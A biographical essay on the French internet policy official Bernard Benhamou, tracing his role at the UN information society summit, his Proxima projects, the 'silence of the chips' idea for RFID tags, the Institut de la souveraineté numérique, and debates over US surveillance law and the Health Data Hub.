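# Bernard Benhamou: from French internet policy official to head of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique

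## The UN summit and the 2006 article on sovereignty, 1997–2006

Bernard Benhamou is a French specialist in internet policy and the secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique (ISN), a think tank founded in 2015. He advised the French delegation to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. From 2007 to 2013 he was the government's delegate for internet uses. Much of his public work concerns digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, or of Europe, to make its own decisions about the digital technologies it depends on.

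### Early work and the ADAE post

According to ICANNWiki's *Bernard Benhamou*, an entry in a wiki on internet governance, Benhamou has a computer science degree from Université Paul Sabatier and developed a prototype for transmitting data in medical teaching in 1983. In 1997 he designed "Passeport pour le Cybermonde" for the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, the science museum in Paris. Atlantico's *Bernard Benhamou*, the author's note on a news site he writes for, describes it as the museum's first fully networked exhibition. The note also credits him with the first conferences on how technology affects public administration at the École nationale d'administration (ENA), the school for senior civil servants, in 1998. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so both "firsts" are best read as his own account. The wiki broadly agrees on the activities. It lists him as teaching at ENA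 from 1997 to 2000 and later being at the Ministry of Education, where he started a 2003 project on the internet in schools.

He next handled foresight and internet governance at the Agence pour le développement de l'administration électronique (ADAE), the state's e-government agency. ICANNWiki dates this job "since 2007", which cannot be right. Its footnote links to the speakers' page of a 2004 conference, and the wiki's edit history shows that an editor added the year to a previously undated sentence. An older version of the wiki page also lists 2003 to 2006 for much the same job.

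Institut Jules-Destrée's *Prospective de l'Internet* (2005) is the programme of a conference in Namur, Belgium, published in a bulletin of December 2004. It lists Benhamou as *chargé de mission*, an official responsible for a particular brief, at ADAE, and names the Foreign Ministry alongside the agency. He therefore held the post by the end of 2004. The 2003 starting date is plausible, but its source is the wiki.

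### What control of the root file allows

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system (DNS) is the directory that translates names into those numbers. The names are organized as a hierarchy, read from right to left. *La régulation de l’Internet par les noms de domaine* gives the example of bib.ulb.be, the library site of a Brussels university. Its top-level domain is .be, the country code for Belgium; others, such as .com, are generic. The next level down is ulb, followed by bib.

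When someone types bib.ulb.be into a browser, the request goes first to a name server, normally the access provider's. If that server does not already hold the answer, it queries a root server to find the .be servers, then one of those to find the university's own server, and finally the university's server for the IP address of bib.ulb.be. The browser can then contact the site. *ICANN prendre acte du tournant numérique* counts 13 root servers worldwide (in practice 13 addresses, with many machines behind them), and the provider's name server uses their tables without verifying them.

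Those tables are copies of one small file, the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it. Whoever controls the file can add a top-level domain, transfer an existing one to another operator, or delete it. If .fr were deleted, French websites and cables would remain intact, but addresses ending in .fr would stop working for most people once the temporary copies held by name servers expired. On 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked for .ru to be removed from the root, but the request was refused.

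His letter went to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN was created in October 1998 on the initiative of the US government, according to *Gouvernance de l'internet et SMSI* (Delahaut, 2006). At the time of the summit it worked under a memorandum of understanding with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the root file, the address book that every country used.

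The US government had suggested that this would be temporary. At a Geneva conference in July 1998, Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, announced that the United States would gradually withdraw in favour of a new international structure. Olivier Muron of France Télécom recalled the promise at a French parliamentary hearing on 8 December 2005, published as OPECST's *La gouvernance mondiale de l'Internet* (2006). Muron had no major objection to ICANN's operational work. His company managed more than ten million internet addresses, and he thought ICANN had done well in distributing them and in opening the sale of domain names to competition. He still wanted the American government to give up sole control.

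At Geneva in 2003 the heads of state could not agree on whether the existing institutions were adequate, and they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group to prepare for the Tunis summit. Groupe de travail sur la gouvernance de l’Internet's *Rapport de base* (2005) describes how the group's 40 members, from governments, companies and civil society, met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. They had to define internet governance, identify the public issues it raised and find common ground on who should do what. Their definition covers the shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes through which governments, the private sector and civil society shape the internet. It includes spam, cybercrime and the needs of poor countries as well as domain names. The deputy Claude Birraux complained when he opened the 2005 hearing that the French press had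 written mostly about ICANN and the DNS.

### The French and European position

Ambassador Jean-Michel Hubert, a former head of the French telecoms regulator, prepared France's positions for Tunis and argued for them in the preparatory sessions, the last of which ran into the night before the opening. His account to OPECST, three weeks after the summit, is the fullest French one from the time. He gave four principles for a new model of international cooperation:

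1. It should build on the existing structures and not replace them.
2. It should contribute to the internet's stability and security, by working out what public policy questions its basic functions raise.
3. Governments should deal mainly with principles of public policy and keep out of day-to-day operation.
4. It should respect the internet's architecture, including interoperability, transparency and the "end to end" principle, under which the network carries data and the intelligence sits in the machines at its edges.

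The EU held the same principles, set out in a Council text of 27 June 2005 and a decision by member states' ambassadors on 9 November. The first and third conceded a good deal to the American side, since they left ICANN in charge of technical coordination and included a promise to companies that ministries would not start running servers. France and the EU still wanted no state to have a privileged role. Peter Zangl, a deputy director-general at the European Commission, told the same hearing that this had been Europe's position since 1998. Hubert admitted that although the objective was simple, the solutions were not.

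According to Zangl, governments at the Tunis summit accepted the principles that none of them may interfere with another country's top-level domain and that all should have an equitable role in internet governance. The first mattered most directly to France because it made .fr a French affair. But the agreement did not change who approved edits to the root file, so the means of interfering with a country's domain remained in the same hands.

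The summit put off the question of who should supervise ICANN and created two processes instead. One was a forum for discussion, due to meet in Athens before the end of 2006. The other was "enhanced cooperation", a vaguer process with a larger role for governments, which the Secretary-General was to launch by the end of March. Hubert also listed issues outside the UN: the future of ICANN's memorandum with the US government, which ran until September 2006, and the standing of the committee through which governments advised ICANN. He thought governments should do more than give advice when asked. His example was a proposed .xxx domain, which ICANN had just dropped from its agenda in Vancouver after realising that it had perhaps paid too little attention to the public interest.

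Catherine Gabay of the employers' federation MEDEF welcomed the summit's outcome, but thought Europe had not been firm enough to prevent a vagueness that countries such as Iran or Cuba might exploit. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 94877* of 2006, a French deputy described the Athens forum as a compromise between the United States and the many countries that refused to leave Washington in control. The United States gave up very little on the point that had divided the summit, and its contract with ICANN lasted until 2016.

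Hubert ended by saying that political positions are weaker in international talks when they lack industrial credibility. The remark anticipates Benhamou's later arguments for industrial policy.

### What Benhamou did for the delegation

The French Sénat lists Benhamou as an adviser to the delegation from 2003 to 2006. In April 2026, testifying under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies, he called himself the ambassador's "sherpa", the official who does the preparatory work for a negotiator (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Benhamou*, 2026). The description fits his post at ADAE, but it is his own. Hubert named no adviser in his address. Zangl thanked Hubert for his part in forming the European position and praised the British presidency for presenting it at Tunis. These sources do not link any particular clause or concession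 to Benhamou, so it would be a mistake to credit him with the delegation's results.

Better evidence of what Benhamou was arguing comes from the Namur conference in March 2005. He was due to speak in a session on how to found internet governance on "balanced and shared sovereignty", alongside the European Commission official who ran the secretariat of ICANN's governmental committee. The organisers' website also holds the French government's *Principes généraux de la gouvernance de l’Internet*, a seven-page set of proposals dated 6 December 2004. It names no author, but the file bears Benhamou's name and session number. He may have written it, or he may only have brought his government's paper.

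The government argued there that the internet's architecture, like a city's, carries a political message, and that states should help shape it. It wanted common standards at every layer, from infrastructure to content, and a network that was neutral towards the content it carried. It also wanted governance to cover more than domain names, and called for European research programmes so that Europe would master the technologies the internet depended on. The government wrote that as the internet came to extend across social activity, it became crucial for states that sovereignty, law and liberty prevail online.

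### The 2006 article

Benhamou developed these ideas with Laurent Sorbier, who had advised Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin on the information society. Their article appeared in the autumn 2006 issue of *Politique étrangère*, the journal of the Institut français des relations internationales. A companion piece in the same issue, *The International Governance of Internet* (La Coste, 2006), identified the upcoming Athens forum as the place where tensions left over from Tunis might surface.

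In *Sovereignty and Digital Networks* (2006), Benhamou and Sorbier start from the premise that the internet's growth challenges both the sovereignty of states and the liberty of citizens. Their main example is American control of domain names. They contrast this control with three principles that, they write, the European Union is trying to save and that could support an agreement on governance compatible with democracy.

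The 2004 proposals help explain these principles. Interoperability means that networks, services and content work together because they follow common standards, which prevents any single supplier from closing off part of the internet. Accessibility concerns who can get online, especially in developing countries. The government had also asked regulators to act where distorted competition kept people from getting access. Neutrality follows from the end-to-end principle. When a network treats all traffic alike, people at its edges can launch new services without asking permission, and the government cited the web as a product of this freedom.

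These principles are slightly odd ones to defend in the name of sovereignty, because neutrality weakens central control, whether from Paris or Washington. Hubert also told the hearing that international cooperation must not lead to the regulation of content. The sovereignty France wanted at the summit was mostly a say in the common rules. This was far from a national internet, and would have been of little use to a state that wanted to filter its citizens' traffic.

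The article's conclusion goes beyond the dispute over names. As Benhamou read it to the Assemblée nationale in 2026, it argues that the internet takes on the shape of states as their essential functions come to need it, so the instruments of sovereignty will soon be inseparable from "the tools of technological power". It also argues that a democratic project must underpin these technologies, and that this is the only question that matters for *souveraineté numérique*.

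The first two steps are convincing. A state that collects taxes and keeps medical records on systems it does not control has lost some of its freedom to act, whoever manages the root file. The third step, the democratic project, does not follow from them, since an authoritarian government could accept both and conclude that it needed tighter control of its networks. The 2004 proposals had also ended with technologies "in the service of a democratic project", and both texts use the image of the internet taking on the contours of its surroundings. This overlap strengthens the case that Benhamou helped write the 2004 proposals, although he could equally have borrowed from them.

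### Who coined "souveraineté numérique"?

Benhamou told the inquiry that the article's last sentence contains the first known use of the term. The wording comes from his own reading of the sentence twenty years later. If that wording is exact, the expression was in print by the autumn of 2006. It is much harder to show that this was the first use, since a single earlier newspaper column or conference talk containing the term would disprove it. No earlier use has come to light, but this is weak evidence because the pairing of noun and adjective is so obvious. The Namur programme and the 2004 proposals both use *souveraineté* without *numérique*, which suggests that the phrase was not yet standard in his circle.

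He also said that the idea had seemed close to science fiction at the time, obscure even to most experts. This is only partly convincing, because governments had just spent two years arguing over sovereignty and the root file, and France had used the word in its official proposals. The less familiar part was the prediction in the conclusion that ordinary state functions would come to depend on other countries' technology.

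Pierre Bellanger, the founder and head of the radio station Skyrock, is also associated with the term "digital sovereignty". Bellanger (2015), in *La souveraineté numérique*, makes a largely economic argument that globalisation has ravaged the working classes, that the internet will devour the middle classes, and that France and Europe have no control over it. He defines digital sovereignty as control of "our destiny on computer networks", a definition Blandin (2016) quotes in *La nouvelle donne numérique externe* when discussing trade and protectionism. This definition is broader and more memorable than anything in the diplomacy of 2005.

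The article precedes the book by years. But Nocetti (2023), in *Souveraineté numérique*, counts only ten years of debate, which would place its start around 2013, and describes the debate as almost entirely technological and industrial at first. That is closer to Bellanger's concerns than to the management of domain names. Benhamou and Sorbier have the better claim to early use of the phrase, and Bellanger probably did more to link it to jobs and industry. The Sénat heard Bellanger on 14 January 2014 and Benhamou and Sorbier a week later.

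## Delegate for internet uses and university teacher, 2003–2013

Benhamou began working on internet use in France before the Geneva summit. On 7 October 2002 Xavier Darcos, the minister for schools, asked him to study how the education system could make better use of the internet. On 29 November Christian Jacob, the minister for the family, gave him a second brief, about households. Both ministers wanted his conclusions by the end of August 2003.

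### The Proxima report

In *Le projet Proxima*, Benhamou (2003) responded to both ministers, arguing that access alone would not close the digital divide. Following the sociologist Manuel Castells, he saw the divide as lying between people who know what to do with the internet and people for whom it is a screen of adverts and games. French users were still mostly young, urban, male, well educated and well off. In a survey for the Industry Ministry, 44% of households without a computer saw no use for one, 37% found the price too high and 12% thought computers too complex. Benhamou blamed the services as much as the machines, because technology-loving managers mostly designed the services for people like themselves. He wanted the state to concentrate on low-income families, older people and women.

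His main proposal, the Proxima project, gave the report its name. Pupils would collect information on the history, geography, heritage and science of their area and put it into shared databases. Common formats and open standards would let schools update or reuse each other's work. Anyone could read the results, but only registered contributors could edit them, and a committee in each education region would settle disputes over accuracy. His model was *Storia e Memoria*, in which more than 1,000 Italian secondary schools had compiled local history from the end of the fascist period.

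Benhamou expected the project to cost little because pupils would do the work as part of their existing coursework. This seems optimistic, since he also wanted a national software architecture and specially built mapping tools that non-specialists could use, which coursework would not provide.

The other recommendations included unlimited flat-rate access over ordinary phone lines, vouchers to pay for help for new users, a label for easy-to-use websites, and more competition in local services on mobile phones. There is no sign that schools ever built the national system. The label and the mobile services arrived in altered form six years later, when Benhamou could create them himself. In 2006 the government was also planning home support for beginners, which resembles his voucher scheme, though it did not credit him with the idea.

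The report also slightly strengthens the case that Benhamou helped write the French governance proposals of December 2004. The proposals took a political view of the internet's architecture, and sixteen months earlier his report had opened with the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's remark that code is law and its architecture is political. The evidence is weak because Lessig had many readers.

### The delegation for internet uses

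The delegation originated in a meeting of an interministerial committee on the information society on 10 July 2003, before Benhamou had handed in his report. A decree of 8 December created it under the education minister. It took over from an earlier office for public internet access and also had to propose ways of getting everyone online and training the public, and to harmonise the work of ministries and public bodies in this area. This remit gave it no power to regulate companies or overrule another ministry.

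The delegation was also very small. In *Question écrite n° 91414*, the deputy Marc Le Fur asked in 2006 what it cost and what it had achieved. The Education Ministry's reply lists eight staff, most redeployed from elsewhere in the ministry, and a delegate who also had another job in the ministry. Travel expenses came to €1,875 in 2004 and €5,570 in 2005. The ministry did not give a total budget. The delegation's projects at that time, all before Benhamou's arrival, included internet safety sessions in schools, a scheme to equip students with laptops and universities with wifi, and a label for public internet access centres.

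Benhamou became delegate for internet uses in 2007, according to Atlantico, though biographical notes differ on the starting date. He answered to the ministries responsible for research and for the digital economy, and the delegation's documents from 2011 carry the names of both.

### Proxima Mobile

His main project as delegate was Proxima Mobile, a portal of free phone services for everyday life. The Maison de la culture, which hosted a talk he gave in French Polynesia, described the portal in *Parole d'un décideur* as a sequel to the 2003 report. Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, the secretary of state for the digital economy, opened the first call for projects on 16 July 2009 with €10 million from the economic recovery plan, according to Afnic, the association that manages .fr.

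The delegation gave a label to services that met its standards and paid part of the cost of building some of them. The Délégation aux usages de l'internet's *Règlement de l'appel à projets européens Open Data Proxima Mobile* (2011) allowed companies, associations and public bodies from anywhere in the EU to apply to one of the later calls. Their service had to be free, carry no advertising, draw on public data, work in at least two EU countries and be simple enough for a first-time user. A jury chaired by the delegate judged the applications on innovation, design and the applicant's finances, among other things. The grant could cover up to 45% of the cost, excluding marketing. Mobile Monday's *Proxima Mobile European Call for Proposals* (2010) gives the same ceiling for an earlier call on "digital cities".

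An applicant therefore had to find more than half the money for a service that could not earn any from users or advertisers. A public body or a company with other income could do that, but a young firm would have struggled to survive on those terms.

In September 2014 the deputy Lionel Tardy asked, in *Question écrite n° 63472*, how the programme had performed against its original aims. The government replied with results but no targets. The portal had 150 services and more than 40,000 visitors a month, and in 2011 it had won a World eGov Forum award. The best-known recipient listed was BlaBlaCar, a car-sharing company that won support in the first calls and had more than 10 million users in 13 countries by 2014. This is weak evidence for the programme, because the government did not say how much BlaBlaCar received or whether it had needed the money.

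Jaccede Mobile is a better example. It maps places that are accessible to disabled people, and more than 15,000 people with reduced mobility used it. The government credited its development entirely to the portal. Légimobile, the phone version of the state's legal information site, had nearly 140,000 regular users, but the state's own publishing office had paid for and done the work.

In *Expériences et perspectives*, Benhamou, Jaffré and colleagues (2012) presented Proxima Mobile as an industrial policy project to support an "ecosystem" of mobile services. The 2011 rules show the limits of that ambition, since developers had to follow the standards of phone makers and operating-system suppliers, by then mainly Apple and Google, although they also had to make their services portable to other platforms. France was subsidising applications that ran on American systems and had no comparable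 programme in this area for the systems themselves.

The claim that the portal was the first of its kind in Europe remains unproven. Atlantico, the Polynesian hosts and the government's reply to Tardy all describe it that way, but none offers a comparison with other countries. The first two were introducing Benhamou, and the third was defending the state's own programme. Much also depends on the definition. The claim may be true of national portals that label outside developers' apps, but that is a much narrower category than public services on mobile phones.

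The government published its reply on 24 February 2015, three weeks after abolishing the delegation that ran the Proxima Mobile portal. *Décret no 2015-113 du 3 février 2015* (Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Industrie et du Numérique, 2015) replaced the delegation with an Agence du numérique, responsible for high-speed broadband, the French Tech start-up programme and public use of digital tools. The decree made no provision for the portal.

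### The Nice conference and the "silence of the chips"

Atlantico also credits Benhamou with coordinating the first European ministerial conference on the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects to networks. It met in Nice on 6 October 2008, during France's presidency of the EU. European Commission's *Internet of Things* (2009), an action plan published the following June, mentions contributions from presidency conferences in Berlin and Lisbon as well as Nice, so the French meeting may not have been the first conference on the subject. It may still have been the first to bring ministers together.

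Much of the discussion concerned radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which are small chips with an antenna and usually no battery. A reader sends out a radio signal that powers the chip, and the chip sends back its number. The number means little by itself, but if a shop sews a tag into a jacket to track its stock, the shop's database links the number to the jacket's size, price and delivery date and, if the customer uses a loyalty card, to the customer.

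Unless someone disables the tag at the till, it will keep responding to any compatible reader within range. A second shop with a reader at its door may not be able to look up the first shop's records, but it can recognise the same number when the jacket comes back a month later and link it to whatever the wearer buys there, without the wearer noticing.

Éric Besson, the French secretary of state for the digital economy, told the meeting, "We have to establish a right to deactivate tags." European Rubber Journal's *EU ministers discuss right to disable RFID tags* also reports a disagreement over whether tags should be off by default. Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner, wanted shops to switch tags off unless the buyer chose to keep them working. Ryo Imura of Hitachi, which makes tags, wanted them left on unless the buyer objected, because they could help with maintenance and recycling after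 the sale. The default matters a good deal when most buyers do not know that the tag exists.

The tags also raised a governance problem familiar from the UN summit. A tag on a jacket or a medicine holds little more than an identifier, so somebody has to assign the numbers and run the directory that links them to information about the product. The Commission proposed management decentralised enough for public authorities around the world to exercise their responsibilities, which was close to the French position on the root file.

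Benhamou called the right to switch tags off *silence des puces*, the "silence of the chips". Rizza and Draetta (2014), in *The “silence of the chips” concept*, credit the term to articles he published in the March–April 2009 issue of the review *Esprit* and in 2012. They explain that the only technical protection until then was to "kill" the tag permanently, which also prevented any later use of it. A silent tag could be switched back on, for instance when the jacket's owner wanted it repaired or recycled.

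The Commission took up the phrase in June 2009, at most three months after the *Esprit* issue. Its action plan promised a technical and legal debate on the "right to silence of the chips", and the digital rights group EDRi used the phrase in the headline of *'Right to the silence of the chips' in the new EC Communication* (2009). The Commission wrote that different authors had used different names for the idea, and it cited the American writer Adam Greenfield without naming Benhamou. Benhamou probably coined the French expression, or at least put it into circulation, but he cannot claim sole credit for the idea.

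The Commission also broadened the meaning of the "silence of the chips". Under its plan, people should be able to disconnect from their networked environment at any time, which goes well beyond disabling a tag in a jacket. But its promise to hold a debate created no legal right. In *La vie privée des objets*, the lawyers Bensoussan and Barbry (2013) counted the silence of the chips among the new rights arising from connected objects. Four years later, in *Données personnelles et objets connectés en Europe* (2017), CVPIP was still calling for it to be codified. Afnic's *Internet des objets* (2021), produced with the think tank Benhamou now runs, still had a section headed "towards" such a right.

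Supporters argued on commercial as well as civil liberties grounds. The editorial in Items' *Internet des objets, choses vues* (2013) warned that the whole sector could suffer if shoppers couldn't switch tags off. It cited Proxi-Produit, a Proxima Mobile service that let people look up consumer products on their phones. Benhamou was thus promoting the use of product data while arguing for a limit on it, which is consistent if the technology's spread depends on consumers' trust.

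Critics quoted by Rizza and Draetta considered the right obsolete, because people leave digital traces that nobody can erase. This is a fair objection to any claim that silent chips would restore privacy in general, but it is less persuasive against the jacket example, where switching off the tag does prevent further readings. Switching off the chip works less well for devices that must transmit to be useful, such as sensors that monitor an elderly person at home. Rizza and Draetta insist that such a person must not be held responsible if something goes wrong while the chip is off.

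### Teaching

The 2003 report's title page lists Benhamou as *maître de conférence* for the information society at Sciences Po, the political science institute in Paris. ICANNWiki translates this as "senior lecturer", which may suggest a more permanent academic career than he had, since Sciences Po also gives the title to outside practitioners who teach seminars. The title page shows that he was teaching there by August 2003, but not when he began or stopped.

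According to a note in Atlantico, he teaches internet governance at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. The note gives no dates and lists the teaching in the present tense alongside his current job at the ISN, so it does not establish that he taught there while he was delegate.

### The end of the post in 2013

According to Atlantico's note, Benhamou left the delegation in 2013, the year the research ministry gave up its share of it. In *Question écrite n° 41710*, Tardy asked why this change had taken 17 months when a decree of May 2012 had already made another minister responsible for new technologies. The ministry blamed staffing, logistics and budgets. A staff committee had considered the plan on 1 July 2013, the staff transfer was complete by 1 August, and a decree of 25 October made the separation official.

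The ministry did not mention Benhamou. His departure may have been part of the reorganisation, but he could also have resigned or reached the end of his appointment. The delegation continued after he left. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale that cites figures from July 2014, the government described it as still running the network of public centres that helped people get online.

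## The Institut de la souveraineté numérique and the case for industrial policy, 2014–2022

Benhamou had left government by January 2014, when a Senate mission on Europe's role in internet governance invited him to testify alongside Laurent Sorbier, his 2006 co-author. Seven months earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had begun to reveal how widely the agency collected data from telephone networks and internet companies.

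### The Senate hearing after Snowden

*Nouveau rôle et nouvelle stratégie pour l’Union européenne dans la gouvernance mondiale* (Morin-Desailly, 2014) contains the minutes of the 21 January hearing. Benhamou began by retreating somewhat, saying that domain names, which had dominated the UN summit, mattered less than the American negotiators had liked to suggest. He said that none of the thirty or so NSA programmes Snowden had exposed concerned domain names. The agency had instead weakened the security of online communications to leave itself "back doors", he said.

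A back door is a deliberate flaw in a product or an encryption standard that lets the agency in without the user's knowledge, but also lets in any criminal or foreign service that finds it. Benhamou thought this had broken an unspoken contract between the internet's creators and its users. As evidence of the economic damage, he cited a 17% fall in orders from emerging countries at Cisco, the American network equipment maker. He also admitted that experts had expected the threat to privacy to come from connected objects, and that few had imagined security services were already exploiting social networks and search engines every day.

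Benhamou wanted Europe to negotiate an agreement with the United States on individual rights, which other democracies could join later. The agreement would also stop security agencies from endangering the network as a whole. He argued that Europeans had neglected the technical bodies that write internet standards and should return to them. He warned against national barriers that would "balkanise" the internet.

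Senator Philippe Dallier asked what a treaty would be worth if the Americans signed it and kept collecting data, and whether it would be better to invest in a European search engine. Benhamou conceded that a superpower could wreck an agreement it had signed, but compared the idea to the law of the sea, where general principles at least give other states something to invoke. The comparison is weak, because a ship in the wrong waters is much easier to spot than a tap on a server. Sorbier, also doubtful, thought trying to regulate the internet head-on from Brussels would achieve nothing, and preferred small, targeted laws, for instance on health data.

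In 2014, Benhamou argued mainly for negotiation and used industry as a supporting point. He said that digital sovereignty had to rest on an industrial reality, and that Nokia's collapse had deprived Europe of one of its tools. Five years later, industry had become his main argument.

### The institute

Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale in October 2020 that he had helped create the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, conceived in 2014 and 2015. CIO Online dates the institute to 2014, while Benhamou later gave 2015. Both dates fit if the project began in 2014 and the institute opened in 2015. It is an association under the law of 1901, the usual form for a French non-profit. Its entry in an online directory, *Institut de la Souveraineté Numérique* (2024), lists its aims as bringing digital and other companies together, educating citizens and their representatives, and proposing technological,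 legal and political measures.

The first issue of its *Cahiers* ("papers") probably appeared in late 2015, because UP' Magazine links the launch to the European court's challenge to transatlantic data agreements and to the car industry's software scandal. Benhamou's editorial criticised the French state as well as the NSA. France's new intelligence law allowed the security services to use "black boxes", algorithms that analyse data about people's communications, and he argued that citizens and their representatives needed to understand such choices. The other contributors included a deputy, a palaeoanthropologist, the president of the French search engine Qwant, an Alcatel-Lucent executive and the head of an association of French software publishers.

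Some of these contributors stood to gain from the policies the institute favoured, but writing for its journal does not make them its funders. The same caution applies to cloud companies. Jacques Marceau, a member of the institute's scientific council, founded a conference called the Assises de la souveraineté numérique. *Livrer 10 000 VM sur notre offre Cloud à la fin 2014* (Cheminat, 2014) reports that the head of Cloudwatt, a state-backed "sovereign cloud" company, spoke at the conference in 2014. These links show only that the people involved moved in the same circles.

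The institute's president, funders, budget, staff size and founders other than Benhamou remain unclear. None of these descriptions gives them, and Benhamou did not volunteer them when the deputy Philippe Latombe asked in 2020 how the institute worked. This matters because Benhamou was asking the state to direct its spending towards European technology companies. The scientific council did at least include people from outside business, among them Éric Peres, a vice-president of the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

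The institute's best-documented publication is *Internet des objets & souveraineté numérique* (2021), a report produced with Afnic and coordinated by Benhamou. It covers connected objects in health, transport, energy, the environment, banking and insurance, and continues his work from the Nice conference. A further report with the Hauts-de-France region is unconfirmed.

### Competition when the service is free

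Competition authorities have traditionally asked whether a merger or a company's conduct will raise prices. In a December 2019 interview, Benhamou gave an example of this approach working. French regulators had made the former telephone monopoly open its local lines to rivals, partly to lower prices for subscribers. But users of a search engine or social network pay nothing. The company earns its money from advertisers, so it can buy every rival or drive it out of business without users seeing a price increase.

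The harm then takes other forms, such as weaker privacy or new companies that never get started. Benhamou made this argument under oath to a Senate inquiry on 23 May 2019 (Longuet, 2019, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur la souveraineté numérique*). He said the risk to innovation and to other companies' survival justified antitrust action just as well as the risk to prices. He repeated the argument in Souveraine Tech's *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés* (2022), and credited Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, with explaining it well.

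His main example was Facebook's purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp, which he thought Europe should have opposed. The European Commission approved the WhatsApp deal in 2014 but never ruled on Instagram, because the EU decides which mergers to review mainly by turnover and Instagram had almost none. This supports his case, since a test designed for companies with paying customers failed to catch one that later became very large. He contrasted these deals with General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell, which the Commission blocked in 2001 even though both companies were American. He also wanted regulators to be able to freeze a merger early, before the companies' lawyers had exhausted every appeal.

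The diagnosis is stronger than the remedy. Authorities can measure the price that advertisers pay, but "capacity for innovation" is much harder to measure. A regulator who blocks the purchase of a tiny company has to guess what it would have become.

At the 2019 hearing, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised digital minister Cédric O's argument that if Europe broke up the American platforms, its internet users would end up on Russian or Chinese ones. Benhamou replied that Chinese companies exported equipment well but hardly exported social networks, and that political control was driving Chinese entrepreneurs abroad. His claim about social networks became less accurate as TikTok spread.

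### Regulation, public purchasing and a change of emphasis

Benhamou told the senators in 2019 that Europe's response must be "above all industrial". He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, was important but far from enough. He recalled American diplomats at the UN summit telling the Europeans that they had no major companies and only knew how to complain. In 2020 he went further, telling deputies that regulation could not hold without European companies to support it.

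This argument combines two claims. The first is that a region needs its own large companies to set technical standards, and can otherwise only react to standards set elsewhere. The second, about enforcement, is that if no European supplier can do a job, a ministry will ask for an exception to any rule against American suppliers and will probably get it. The second claim is easier to test, and the health data case below supports it. The first is too strong if it means that rules are useless without large local companies, since Benhamou himself noted that many countries had copied the GDPR.

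His preferred tool was public purchasing. Drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, he argued that the US government had paid for much of the research behind the iPhone while urging free markets on other countries. He often cited the American Small Business Act of 1953, which steers part of federal purchasing towards smaller companies. A grant helps a young firm build a product, but a government contract also gives it a demanding customer, regular income and a reference to show other buyers, as NASA's orders did for SpaceX.

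This proposal improved on his own work as delegate. A purchasing policy would have given developers a paying customer, whereas Proxima Mobile's rules had barred them from earning income from users or advertisers.

The American law is an imperfect model. It covers small firms in every trade, not only innovative ones, and a company loses its advantage when it outgrows the size limit. A similar law could help European start-ups through their first years but might not produce the "European letters" that Benhamou wanted to add to GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). A European version also faced a legal obstacle. Britain had opposed it as a distortion of competition, although Benhamou said in 2019 that many lawyers thought France could introduce one for innovative purchases without breaking EU law.

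By 2022 he was describing a move from defensive to offensive sovereignty. He told Souveraine Tech that when the institute began, people had understood sovereignty as quotas, tax barriers and other restrictions, but that the aim now had to be developing European technology. He called attempts to build a "European Google" absurd and wanted to concentrate on health, energy and the environment, transport, and financial technology. He had given the senators much the same list in 2019, so the change was mostly in emphasis.

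His position had shifted more since 2014, when he put his hopes in a treaty and worried about a fragmented internet. In 2020 he wanted European companies to process Europeans' data inside Europe. The two positions are compatible, since a French hospital can keep its records in France on an otherwise open network, but the later one relies much less on American goodwill.

### How US law applies to data in Europe

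He cared about a cloud company's nationality as well as the location of its servers because of two American laws. The Cloud Act of 2018 confirms that US investigators, typically in a criminal case, can use a warrant or other valid order to demand data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction, even if the data are stored in France. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US agencies to target foreigners outside the United States to gather intelligence, and to compel American providers to help. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but not each target, and the provider has to keep the request secret.

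Because of such surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, an agreement for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Terra Nova (2022), a French think tank, pointed out that the United States can be an ally and still have different economic interests and a different idea of privacy. Benhamou sometimes overstated the problem. He told deputies that an order President Trump signed in January 2017 had removed all privacy protection from foreigners under US law. The order only directed federal agencies to exclude foreigners from one statute, the Privacy Act, as far as other laws allowed.

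In 2019 he supported keeping data in Europe but was unsure that this would be enough to protect it from the Cloud Act. By 2020 he had concluded that companies handling sensitive data must have their real headquarters in Europe. Because the EU treaties leave national security to member states, he thought France could impose this requirement itself. Deciding what counts as sensitive is difficult, however. He had told the senators that Linky, France's smart electricity meter, could reveal a household's ethnicity or religion, and he told deputies that walking patterns could predict illness. If he is right, a rule for sensitive data would soon cover most data about people.

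In 2020, Latombe asked Benhamou about the prospect of a third EU–US data transfer agreement and a third defeat in court. Benhamou said such a defeat would show that the EU had learned nothing. The Commission adopted a third agreement in 2023, and Latombe challenged it. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, so transfers under the agreement remained lawful.

### The Health Data Hub

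The Health Data Hub is a state platform that gives researchers access to French medical data, partly to develop artificial intelligence. It grew out of a 2018 report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. In 2019 the project's managers chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host it, without a dedicated tender.

Microsoft is subject to both the Cloud Act and FISA, wherever it stores the data. The hub removes names and other direct identifiers, but a detailed medical history can still identify a person. Encryption protects stored files from outsiders, but researchers have to decrypt the data to analyse them, and their protection then depends partly on the company running the machines.

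In its defence, the government said that no French provider could offer the necessary security and analytical tools in time. On 13 October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the platform, although it accepted that it could not rule out a US request for the data. The following month the health minister promised to move to another solution within two years.

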